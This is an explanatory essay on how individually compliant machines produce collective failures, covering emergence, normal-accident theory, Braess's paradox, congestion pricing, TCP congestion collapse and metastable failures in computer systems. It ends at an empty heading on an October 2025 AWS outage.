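# How individually controlled machines produce collective outcomes nobody chose

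## Controlling the parts and controlling the whole

Machines that act without constant human guidance usually have somebody responsible for each of them. A driverless car has an operator, a power station has a control room, a trading program belongs to a firm, and each must follow rules and pass tests. Component-level control means applying rules, tests or supervision to one machine at a time. Aggregate behaviour is what a whole population of machines does, and it can be measured only for the population as a whole. Examples include the total load on a power line, the average speed on a road, a market price, and the share of a group that holds some opinion.

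Controlling each machine well does not guarantee that the machines will behave well together. Each machine can meet its own requirement while the group fails to meet its requirement, because the group's requirement depends on what the machines do jointly.

Suppose ten car chargers on one street each have a limiter that keeps them at or below 1 kW, and the feeder, the cable that supplies the street, can carry 8 kW. (Real chargers draw more, but small numbers keep the sums easy.) An inspector who checks each charger will find it within its limit, but when all ten run at full power, they draw 10 kW, 2 kW more than the feeder can carry.

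Let xᵢ be the power that charger i draws. Each charger must satisfy xᵢ ≤ 1, and the ten together must satisfy x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ ≤ 8. The ten individual limits do not imply the limit on the total. More generally, let Aᵢ be the set of actions that machine i's own rules allow, and let G be the set of joint actions (x₁, …, xₙ) that are acceptable for the population. Component-level control keeps each xᵢ inside Aᵢ, but this guarantees an acceptable joint action only if every combination of allowed actions lies in G. On this street, the combination (1, 1, …, 1) is allowed but lies outside G because its total is 10.

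Sometimes one can choose individual rules that guarantee a property of the whole. Here, limiting each charger to 0.8 kW would keep the total within the feeder's capacity. A compositional guarantee is a proof that the whole has a stated property if every component meets a stated condition. The tighter limit has drawbacks, though. When only five cars are charging, they get 4 kW between them and half of the feeder's capacity goes unused. If an eleventh household buys a charger with the same limit, the possible total rises to 8.8 kW, which is above the feeder's capacity, even though the first ten chargers haven't changed.

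The same gap exists when the machines are AI agents, programs built on a language model that use tools to carry out a task. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) states in its working definitions that good behaviour by the components does not always produce good behaviour by the system, so one has to assess effects at the system level.

### What control of a quantity requires

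To control a quantity, somebody has to measure it, have a target for it and be able to act on it. A household has a display, a limit and a switch for its own charger. Even if all ten chargers on a street are controlled this way, nobody controls their total if any of the three requirements is missing for the street. The feeder may have no meter. It may have a meter, but nobody responsible for keeping the reading under 8 kW. Or the grid company may see that the reading is too high but have no way to turn a charger down, only a fuse that cuts off the whole street.

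Sending the reading to every charger would not fix this. Suppose each charger stops when the last minute's total was above 8 kW and starts again when it was below. When all ten run, the meter shows 10 kW, so they all stop. The meter then shows 0, so they all start again. The total is too high every other minute, even though each charger follows a rule that would be sensible if it were the only one using it. A single device that read the same meter and made two chargers wait would hold the total at 8 kW.

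### Emergence, and whether the word explains anything

An emergent property is a property of the whole that no component has alone and that arises from how the components interact. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson made the best-known scientific case for taking such properties seriously. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that somebody who knew those laws could therefore reconstruct the world from them.

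Anderson's argument compares molecules of increasing size. The relevant laws treat a molecule and its mirror image alike, and a state that stays constant over time must have the same symmetry. In ammonia, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip, the nitrogen tunnels through the base and back some 30 billion times a second, so the lasting state is an equal mixture of both orientations, as this symmetry requires. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that frequency. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier again and does not flip at any measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about forty atoms, keeps the form it has. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but the larger ones show a lasting asymmetry that the laws do not have. Anderson also noted that physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some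 very cold materials, for thirty years before anyone explained it.

Similarly, a complete set of rules for each machine does not describe what a population of machines will do. Anderson was cautious about extending the physics that far. He allowed that simple physical systems and complex cultural ones may have no useful parallel beyond the general point that taking a whole apart is often possible, while building it up from its parts nearly always fails.

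The philosopher Mark Bedau used that difficulty to define weak emergence. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) considers a system with a rule for how its small parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, such as the starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly to see what happens. Bedau contrasted this with strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that nothing in its parts accounts for, and dismissed that idea as "uncomfortably like magic".

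Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Now start with the R pentomino, a certain cluster of five living cells, and ask whether the number of living cells will grow forever. The rule is simple, the start is known and chance plays no part, but there is no known shortcut to the answer. One has to run it. After 100 steps the grid holds five stable blocks, a blinking figure, a "glider" that travels across the grid and some clusters that are still changing. (The growth does stop, at step 1,103.)

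Philosophers disagree about whether "emergent" means anything more than "hard to predict". Bedau thought it did, because even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps, which makes the need to simulate a fact about the system and not about human limits. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, which tries to repair Bedau's account, cites Wilson's objection that a definition based on what one can derive concerns knowledge and not the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* finds the same ambiguity earlier, in C. D. Broad, who in 1925 called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes.

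In *The Futility of Emergence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) objects to treating "emergence" as an explanation in its own right. He argues that, used this way, it fits every possible outcome, so accepting it doesn't let anyone predict anything new. He doesn't object to saying "X emerges from Y" when Y is a specific model that can be judged on its merits.

This seems right, and the better defences of the term in effect accept it. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, counts a property as emergent when one can ignore most of the detail about the parts and still predict the whole from a few coarse quantities. The standard case is temperature, which depends on the average energy of the particles, though a single particle has no temperature. Herd immunity is closer to a population of machines. A person with measles infects around fifteen others if nobody is immune. If everyone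 mixes with everyone, that number falls below one once more than 14 people in 15 are immune, and an outbreak dies out before it reaches most unvaccinated people. No individual has herd immunity, but one can calculate and check its threshold, and the model of who infects whom fully explains it.

Carroll and Parola (2024) point out in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* that the term still has no agreed meaning. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the term from physics to computer science, discusses unpredictability as one common criterion and connects it with resistance to control. Outcomes that people cannot foresee are hard to control, but predictable outcomes can also go uncontrolled. Anyone could have predicted the 10 kW on the charger street by simple addition, so it is not emergent by Bedau's definition, yet nobody controlled it.

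### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

Engineers and sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether people can safely run certain systems of interacting parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow started the argument with his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

Perrow's theory has two variables, coupling and interactive complexity. Coupling, in its broad sense, is any link through which one machine's action changes another's situation, such as a shared road, price, voltage or message board. It is tight when there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (Perrow, quoted in *when accidents are normal*). In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot wait, their order cannot change and there is only one way to get the job done. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect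 one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot understand in time.

Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's later encyclopedia article, describes a dam as tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails, the reason is plain but the consequences can't be stopped. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a colleague can fill in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that small failures in such a plant will eventually combine in a way no designer foresaw, and that the damage will spread before anyone understands what is happening. He called this a system accident, and described it as "normal" because it comes with the design, however rarely it happens.

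Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three had failed before, the fourth was a newly installed safety device, and operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some potentially catastrophic systems, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

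Perrow bases this strong conclusion on system accidents, which are rare. By his own account, most accidents are ordinary component failures, and several of the most famous disasters of the 1980s, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, were not system accidents.

A group at Berkeley took the opposite approach and studied hazardous organisations that rarely had accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) names an electricity grid operator, air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, and describes the carriers in detail. Almost the entire crew of a carrier changes about every forty months, many of its members are very young, and aircraft take off and land at short intervals on a crowded deck. The paper attributes the carriers' safety to constant retraining and an unusual distribution of authority.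 Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking anyone, and faces no penalty for being wrong. The operations manuals described single tasks minutely but rarely explained how the tasks fitted together, which crews learned at sea. When one ship lost two weeks of preparation to budget cuts, the risks to people and equipment visibly rose.

According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, accidents and other causes destroyed 776 US naval aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Some of that improvement must be due to better hardware, because the Navy adopted angled decks and new landing aids after the Second World War.

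Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, thought both sides were wrong. They argued that air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors, restricting handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or divert a plane. If so, these systems' decades of safe operation show that loosely coupled systems can be safe, which Perrow never disputed. They also argued that Perrow was wrong to treat backup equipment as the only engineering remedy. Backups do add complexity and can themselves cause accidents, as at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, where a piece of metal added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, put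 slack between its parts or monitor it better.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which systems count as tightly coupled, and neither camp provided a scale for measuring coupling before an accident happens. I think Dulac and colleagues have the stronger evidence on the practical question, because designers can add slack.

Perrow's system accidents begin with something failing, but Dulac and colleagues also included accidents in which every part works correctly, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a spurious signal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early, so the probe crashed. Dulac and colleagues concluded that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can examine a single valve and learn whether it is reliable,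 but not whether the plant is safe.

### Three sources of unchosen outcomes

Congestion is one way that sound components can produce a bad result. It is the loss of performance that follows when many users draw on one limited resource. In the earlier example of the charger street, every charger draws on the same 8 kW, and a household that plugs in its car has no reason to count the others. Congestion can happen even when the machines are simple and don't communicate with each other.

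A second mechanism is feedback between machines, in which the effects of an action change later actions. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does, while positive feedback amplifies it. Suppose each charger holds its power at 1 kW whatever the voltage. Power is voltage times current, so a charger that draws 4.3 amps at 230 volts draws 4.5 amps at 220. When heavy use lowers the street's voltage, every charger draws more current, which lowers the voltage further. This effect soon dies away on a strong cable, but on a weak one the voltage can collapse even though every charger stays at or below its permitted 1 kW.

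Failures can form a similar loop. If two cables that can each carry 8 kW split a 10 kW load equally, each carries 5 kW, which is within its limit. If one trips, the other has to carry all 10 kW and trips as well. This is a cascading failure, in which each failure raises the stress on the remaining parts and causes more failures.

The remaining mechanism is correlated response, in which many machines do the same thing at once because they share a design, a model or a trigger. If each of the ten chargers runs half of the time, independently of the others, the street draws 5 kW on average and the feeder is overloaded only when nine or ten chargers run together. That happens in 11 of the 1,024 equally likely combinations, or about 1 per cent of the time. If all ten instead follow the same cheap-electricity signal, which is also on half of the time, the average is still 5 kW and each charger runs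 just as often, but the feeder is overloaded half of the time.

Correlated failures also defeat backups, which protect a system only if they do not all fail together. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight out of Miami because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three oil plugs.

The mechanisms often occur together. For example, the chargers that switched on and off every minute shared a feeder, reacted to a total they themselves produced, and followed identical rules.

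A broken component is a different problem. If one faulty charger draws 5 kW and four healthy ones draw 1 kW each, the feeder carries 9 kW, but an inspector can find the fault by testing that charger and solve the problem by replacing it. When ten healthy chargers draw 10 kW together, there is no faulty charger to replace. A deliberate attack is also different, because somebody chose the outcome. An intruder who switches on all ten chargers at six o'clock produces the same 10 kW as an ordinary busy evening, but the first remedy is to keep the intruder out.

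Real events can mix these. Say a branch falls on the line and the street loses power for a day. A crew clears the branch and restores the power, ten cars with empty batteries start charging at once, and the breaker trips. The crew resets it and it trips again. The street is now in a metastable state, a bad condition that sustains itself after its original cause is gone. More repairs to the line will not help, and somebody has to turn the chargers back on a few at a time.

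## A new road that makes every driver slower

A driver or navigation program does nothing wrong by picking the quickest route, but how quick a route is depends on how many others pick it. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every journey take longer, even with the same number of cars.

In a simple example of this result, called Braess's paradox, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, some through A and the rest through B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are long but wide, and each takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The drivers split evenly, because if one route had more cars, it would be slower and some of its drivers would switch. With 2,000 cars on each route, everyone takes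 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a road from A to B that takes no time at all. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End spends 20 minutes on each narrow road and arrives after about 40 minutes. Others follow, and each uses both narrow roads instead of one, which slows traffic on them. When 2,500 drivers use the new road and the rest are still divided evenly between the old routes, the new route takes 65 minutes, as long as the trip took before the road opened. But the old routes now take 77.5 minutes, so the remaining drivers switch too. In the end, all 4,000 drivers use both narrow roads, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

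A driver who returns to an old route swaps a 40-minute road for a 45-minute one, so the trip takes 85 minutes instead of 80. The traffic is at an equilibrium: no driver can save time by changing route alone. If everyone ignored the new road, each driver would save 15 minutes, but then any one of them could save another 25 by using it. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) compares this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, although both would do better if neither did.

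In Braess's own example, every road slows as traffic grows. The English translation of the article, *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), gives a journey time of 83 without the extra road and 92 with it. Braess concluded that central control of traffic can benefit even drivers who think they could find a better route themselves.

### How bad an equilibrium can get

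The price of anarchy in traffic is usually the total travel time of all drivers at equilibrium divided by the lowest total achievable. With the new road open, a controller could achieve the lowest average by sending 500 drivers over it and 1,750 along each old route. The 500 would take 45 minutes and the others 67.5, for an average of 64.7. The equilibrium average is 80 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

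The equilibrium travel time with the new road is 80/65, or about 1.23, times what it is without the road. *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* (2026) calls this the Braess ratio, and the paradox occurs whenever the ratio is above 1.

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved that the price of anarchy is never more than 4/3 if the delay on every road is linear, meaning a fixed time plus an amount proportional to the traffic. This limit applies to networks of any size and shape, and it also applies when a routing protocol, rather than the user, sends traffic along the quickest path.

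The proof adds the traffic to the network in two halves. A road with delay aT + b has a total travel time of aT² + bT, so one more car adds 2aT + b. If T is the equilibrium traffic, then at half that traffic one more car adds 2a(T/2) + b = aT + b, which is the delay each driver faces at equilibrium. No driver at equilibrium has a quicker route, so halving the equilibrium traffic on every road gives the lowest possible total travel time for half of the drivers. That total is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total, because there are half as many drivers and their delays fall by at most half. In the example, 2,000 drivers take 40 minutes each, which makes 80,000 driver-minutes, compared with 320,000 at equilibrium.

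Each of the other 2,000 drivers then adds at least 80 minutes to the total, 40 of their own and 40 spread over everyone else, so together they add at least 160,000. No plan for all 4,000 can therefore take less than 240,000 driver-minutes, which is three quarters of the equilibrium total. The example would reach the limit of 4/3 if the wide roads took 40 minutes instead of 45, because the new road would then lengthen each journey from 60 minutes to 80.

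Delays on real roads can rise much more steeply than this as traffic increases. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that the price of anarchy has no upper limit when delays can rise steeply enough. But they also proved that the total travel time at equilibrium never exceeds that of the best plan for twice as much traffic.

### Traffic volumes and what drivers know

One objection to the paradox is that it needs particular traffic volumes. This is true, but the range can be wide. These are the journey times in the example for different numbers of drivers:

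| Drivers | Minutes without the new road | Minutes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 |
| 4,500 | 67.5 | 90 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 |

The new road shortens trips when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers, slows everyone down when there are between 3,000 and 9,000, and goes unused when there are 9,000 or more. The same road could shorten each driver's trip by 15 minutes at midday and lengthen it by 15 minutes in the rush hour. In Braess's example, the paradox also depends on traffic, appearing at a flow of 6 but not at 2 or 20.

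The number of drivers can also depend on journey time. Levinson (2026), in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, modelled people who could give up trips that became too slow, and tried 143 combinations of how many people wanted to travel and how easily delay put them off. The extra road slowed journeys in 97 of them, and fewer people travelled in all 97. Levinson chose the combinations to map where the paradox occurs, so the results don't show what share of real roads would have this effect.

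Real drivers don't know the travel time on every road, but in this example they hardly need to. With only 4,000 cars, a narrow road can never take more than 40 minutes, and the wide road it replaces always takes 45. A driver who knows this will use the new road whatever the others do. If drivers are less attentive and switch only when they would save more than 10 minutes, they stop switching once 3,000 of them use the new road. Those 3,000 take 70 minutes and the other 1,000 take 80, so everyone is still slower than before.

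*Exploring Braess’ paradox in pedestrian evacuation traffic* (2025) combined experiments on people leaving a venue with a model of their choices. In busy evacuations, the paradox did not arise if people knew the whole network, but it could arise if they knew only part of it. The study concluded that the paradox is unlikely to be common among pedestrians.

A harder problem is that the paradox compares two equilibria, but real traffic changes through the day and may never reach one. Traffic made up of daily commuters on familiar roads probably comes closest.

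### Evidence from real streets

Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device, built by Cohen and Horowitz, that shows the same effect with springs and strings. A weight hangs from two springs joined by a taut string, with two longer strings hanging slack beside them. Cutting the taut string makes the weight rise, because the slack strings tighten and the two springs share the load. The taut string corresponds to the new road, and the distance from the support to the weight corresponds to the journey time.

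The evidence from public roads is mostly stories about closures. UMass Amherst's *The Braess Paradox* presents two as real-life cases. After road building in Stuttgart in the late 1960s, traffic did not improve until the city closed a section of new road. In New York, congestion eased when the city closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990. People often add Seoul, where traffic around the city sped up after the Cheonggye Expressway was removed.

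None of these cases isolates the mechanism. Earth Day in 1990, for example, fell on a Sunday. To observe the paradox, researchers would have to show that the same number of drivers making the same trips arrived sooner because the closure changed their routes. Traffic can also thin out after a closure because people stop making trips. After a fire put a bridge in Rouen out of use in 2012, the other bridges carried more cars, but the total number of crossings fell. In Levinson's model, that drop would be evidence against the paradox, because closing a harmful road makes travel quicker and should attract trips. Speeds also change for reasons unrelated to route choice, such as stop-and-go waves or stalled robotaxis. The rest of the evidence for the paradox is inferred from models.

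Estimates of how common the paradox is vary. In 1983 Steinberg and Zangwill calculated that, under certain assumptions, a random new route is about as likely to cause it as not. In 2008 Youn, Gastner and Jeong identified roads in Boston, New York and London whose closure should shorten journeys. But Stefan Flügel, a researcher at the Norwegian Institute of Transport Economics, which simulates real road networks, consulted colleagues and told Science Norway for its article *Closing a road can reduce traffic* that the phenomenon had almost never appeared in Norway. The 1983 result and the Norwegian experience can both be right, since planners don't place new roads at random.

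Navigation apps could make such equilibria more common, because they show shortcuts to drivers who would not have found them. They can also slow drivers down without a new road. If an app sends all 4,000 drivers to whichever of the original two routes was quicker yesterday, they all end up on the same narrow road and take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes instead of 65. The next day the app sends them all to the other route, with the same result. This is a correlated response, like that of the chargers that all switched on and off together.

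The remedy is to give different drivers different advice. *Hard and Soft Closing of Roads* tested this in a traffic model of Singapore, calibrated and checked against survey and GPS data. Removing certain roads from the model spread the traffic and helped drivers overall. A "soft closing", in which only some drivers are told that a road is unavailable, improved the use of the network further. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* also studies steering drivers by advice, in Braess's four-junction network. Both studies used modelled traffic, so they are evidence of what an app could do but don't measure how apps have affected real streets.

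### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

A driver choosing a route considers their own travel time but not the delay they cause other people. A congestion charge makes them pay for that delay. In the example, one more car on a narrow road with T cars delays each of them by a hundredth of a minute, or T/100 minutes in all. In the best plan, each narrow road carries 2,250 cars, so the charge for using one should equal the value of 22.5 minutes, which is $7.50 for somebody who values an hour at $20.

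With this charge, a driver on an old route travels for 67.5 minutes and pays one charge, which together are equivalent to 90 minutes. A driver on the new route travels for 45 minutes and pays two charges, which also comes to 90. Nobody gains by switching, and the average journey time falls from 80 minutes to 64.7 without anyone having to assign routes.

The drivers are still worse off at first, because they now bear a cost worth 90 minutes instead of 80. They end up better off only if the city returns the money or spends it on something they value. In this network, every driver has to use at least one narrow road, so charging for the first one changes nobody's route. A charge worth 22.5 minutes on the new road alone would produce the same traffic, and each driver would bear a cost of only 67.5 minutes.

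Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* that existing schemes are far from the theoretical ideal because they cover only some roads and times, often at a flat rate. In Manhattan, for example, most cars entering south of 60th Street at peak hours have paid $9 a day since 5 January 2025, however far they drive inside the zone. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents a trip, and Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50.

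The MTA, which runs the scheme, reported in its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) that 11 per cent fewer vehicles entered the zone from January to October 2025 than it would have expected from earlier counts. Average speeds at peak hours rose 4.6 per cent on the previous year but remained low. Weekday traffic in October moved at 8.3 miles per hour, up from 8.1. Speeds improved much more on the bridges and tunnels into the zone. In the morning rush, traffic in the Holland Tunnel went from 10.8 to 16.2 miles per hour. Some drivers also changed when they travelled, and weekday entries rose only in the hour before the peak charge begins at 5 a.m.

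Cook and colleagues used Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted combination of other large American cities. They estimated that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11 per cent, with a gain of 15 per cent in the first four months and 10 per cent after that. The smaller later gain fits the idea that some drivers returned once they learned that the streets were faster. This design measures the effect of the charge better than a comparison with the previous year, which can't separate the charge from everything else that changed. The speed figures from the two comparisons also cover somewhat different roads.

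Cook and colleagues found little sign that traffic had moved to roads outside the zone, which opponents of the charge had predicted. On roads where at least 80 per cent of drivers also crossed the zone, speeds rose by 6.4 per cent on average. Trips entirely outside the zone became only 0.4 to 1.9 per cent faster, but there are so many of them that these gains make up most of the benefit to drivers. The researchers attribute the size of the effects to how steeply delays rise with traffic, which means that small cuts in traffic produce large gains in speed.

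The later evidence is more mixed. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reported in October that fewer vehicles were entering than in the first year, but that the city's speed indicator, based on yellow taxis, had fallen. That indicator doesn't show how slow the streets would have been without the charge. The scheme was still running in November 2026, according to Land Line's *Did DOT flip on congestion pricing?*, with a federal appeal pending and a toll increase to $12 due in 2028.

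Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that, under this design, the charge falls much more heavily on people driving their own cars than on users of taxis, ride-hailing and delivery services, although private cars are a minority of the traffic inside the zone. The people who drive or hire most of the vehicles causing delays there therefore have little reason to change what they do, and charging private cars more would not fix this.

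## Internet and cloud failures caused by computers retrying

Computers that share a network link delay one another, much as cars on a narrow road do, but computers also respond to delays by adding traffic. A computer that gets no reply usually sends its message again. If the reply was merely late, the second copy adds to the load on an already slow network and delays more replies.

This happened on the internet in October 1986, when it had about 10,000 users, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that data between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. At that speed, a page of 2,000 characters took nearly seven minutes to send instead of half a second.

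Computers on the internet split data into packets. Under TCP, the set of rules that most of them use to deliver data reliably, the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive. If no acknowledgement comes before a timer runs out, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. The TCP standard suggested setting the timer to twice the average round-trip time. This works on a quiet network, but as a link fills up, queues make round trips longer and much more variable. Jacobson calculated that the suggested setting could cope with loads of up to 30 per cent of capacity. At 75 per cent, one should expect round-trip times to vary by a factor of sixteen, and many timers therefore run out while the packet is still waiting in a queue.

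A computer is right to resend a lost packet, because the data would be incomplete without it, but it can't distinguish a lost packet from a late one. In a test, Jacobson had four computers at the laboratory each send a megabyte to a partner at the university over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes a second. Of the 11,000 packets they sent, 4,000 were repeats. One transfer got 8 kilobytes a second, two got 5 and the fourth got half a kilobyte. Unneeded packets took up about a quarter of the link's capacity. Jacobson chose the settings to cause congestion, but they were close to common practice.

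Jacobson found that Berkeley's version of TCP was misbehaving in the 1986 collapse and that it could be tuned to work better in bad conditions. But the timer setting came from the published standard, so a computer that followed the standard exactly would still have added to the collapse.

### The rules that ended the collapse

Jacobson and a colleague, Mike Karels, changed how computers sent data without changing the network itself. They wanted a connection that was running steadily to send a new packet into the network only when an old one left. They gave TCP a timer that accounted for variation in round-trip times, which ended nearly all the needless resending. If a packet needed several retries, the sender waited exponentially longer before each one. They also changed how a sender sets its window, the number of packets it can have in transit at once.

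A new connection has no acknowledgements to pace it, and the old software sent a full window of packets at once. With slow start, the sender begins with a window of one packet and adds one for every acknowledgement, so the window doubles each round trip and reaches 32 packets after five. In one trace, a connection without slow start used only 35 per cent of the available capacity and sent some data five times, whereas with slow start it resent nothing.

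The next part is additive increase and multiplicative decrease. After a loss, the sender takes half of its old window as a target, returns to it by slow start, and then adds only one packet per round trip until the next loss. The cut is large and the increase small because a network overfills easily and drains slowly. Jacobson could use lost packets as the signal of congestion because damage in transit destroyed less than 1 per cent of packets on most paths, so a missing packet almost always meant that a queue somewhere was full. When he reran the four-computer test with the new rules, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats.

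These rules also push senders towards equal shares, although no computer assigns the shares and no sender knows how much the others send. Chiu and Jain (1989) explained why in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*. Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 100 packets per round trip, and one sends 80 while the other sends 20. The link is full, so both halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Each then adds one packet per round trip, and 25 round trips later they fill the link again with 65 and 35. After the next cut and recovery they send 57.5 and 42.5, and after another about 54 and 46. Every cut halves the gap between them, and the increases leave it unchanged. If both senders cut their rates by the same number of packets, the gap would stay at 60. If both raised and lowered their rates by the same percentage, the first would always send four times as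 much as the second.

This argument assumes that both senders get the signal at the same moment, but on a real link one may lose a packet when the other doesn't. In Jacobson's second test, two transfers got 8 kilobytes a second and two got 4.5, which Jacobson attributed to the receivers' software. He also noted that senders can keep the total within capacity but cannot guarantee fair shares. Only the gateways, the machines where the streams of packets meet, have the information needed to do that.

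### Why nearly every sender has to slow down

A sender that never cuts its rate will take most of the link, because the others back off whenever it causes a loss. Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, warned that this gives software makers a reason to sell a "faster TCP", and that if they all did, the internet would be chronically congested again. Software makers can also get a larger share without changing TCP, by opening more connections. If every connection gets an equal share, a web browser that opens four gets four times as much as a browser that opens one.

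Floyd simulated three TCP transfers sharing a link with a sender that had no congestion control. That sender's packets then had to cross a final connection with only 9 per cent of the shared link's capacity, where the network dropped any excess. When the sender transmitted at less than 1 per cent of the shared link's capacity, 99 per cent of the capacity carried useful data. When it transmitted at 131 per cent, the useful share fell to 11 per cent. The sender never delivered more than 8.4 per cent of the shared link's capacity, so at the higher rate most of its packets took capacity from the other three transfers and were then dropped. Floyd built the scenario to show the danger, and it doesn't measure how often this happens.

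The sender is like the driver in Braess's example who saves time by taking the new road, except that most computers on the internet have kept cooperating. One likely reason is that people use whatever TCP comes with their operating system without thinking about it. The IETF, the internet's standards body, also reviews new sending rules for their effect on other traffic, but it can't stop anyone from using them. The developers of CUBIC and BBR, two newer sets of rules, deployed them widely without waiting for a published standard, according to the IETF's *New CC Algorithms* (2024). BBR, which Google developed, also takes growing delay into account, because delay can reveal congestion before any packet is lost, according to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*. Senders can therefore follow different rules, as long as nearly all of them slow down when the network is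 full.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Floyd described the 1986 type of collapse as a stable condition. It was metastable, like the street whose breaker kept tripping after the line was repaired. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes the same pattern, called metastable failure, in large computer systems. The trigger may be a burst of traffic or a faulty update, and a feedback loop then keeps the system overloaded.

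A server that can handle 100 requests a second might normally receive 80. Its clients, the programs that send the requests, wait one second for an answer and make up to three attempts. If a background task takes half of the server's capacity for a minute, 30 more requests arrive each second than the server can handle, so a queue forms and the wait soon exceeds one second. The clients then give up waiting and retry each request twice, which raises the load to 240 requests a second.

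When the background task ends, the server can handle 100 requests a second again, but it still receives 240. If its queue holds 1,000 requests, the queue stays full and each request waits ten seconds, but its client gives up after one. The server works at full capacity and produces no useful answers, so the clients keep retrying. The overload continues even though nothing is broken any more and users still want only the 80 requests a second that the server handled easily before.

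Every request can turn into three, so the server is certain to recover by itself only if users send fewer than 100/3, or about 33, requests a second. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calls a system below this threshold stable and one above it vulnerable. To end the overload in the example, an operator has to stop the retries, add a lot of capacity or temporarily turn away more than half of the users. Clients of any kind can cause this sort of overload. For example, AI agents can flood a job queue, and stalled robotaxis can flood a queue for human help.

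Companies run their systems in the vulnerable range on purpose because it is cheaper. To be stable at 80 requests a second with three attempts each, the server would need to handle 240 a second. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handles 90 per cent of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

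To find out how common these failures are, Huang and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports. Counting one case from inside Twitter, they identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, though some reports lacked the detail to be certain. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and one at IBM lasted over three days. The list includes at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. Because companies mostly publish reports about serious incidents, the study can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary overload becomes metastable, but it does show that metastable failures recur in some of the worst outages.

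The Twitter failure did not need retries. During a test at peak load, requests piled up in a queue and filled the memory. The software had to spend more time clearing memory, which slowed the requests and lengthened the queue. More and more requests failed until engineers removed enough load.

Bronson and colleagues did not settle how to protect a system from metastable failures that nobody has seen before. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models of queues with simulations and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable to them. The paper demonstrates the method on a simple example, which is much easier to model than a company's whole network.

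### The AWS outage of October 2025

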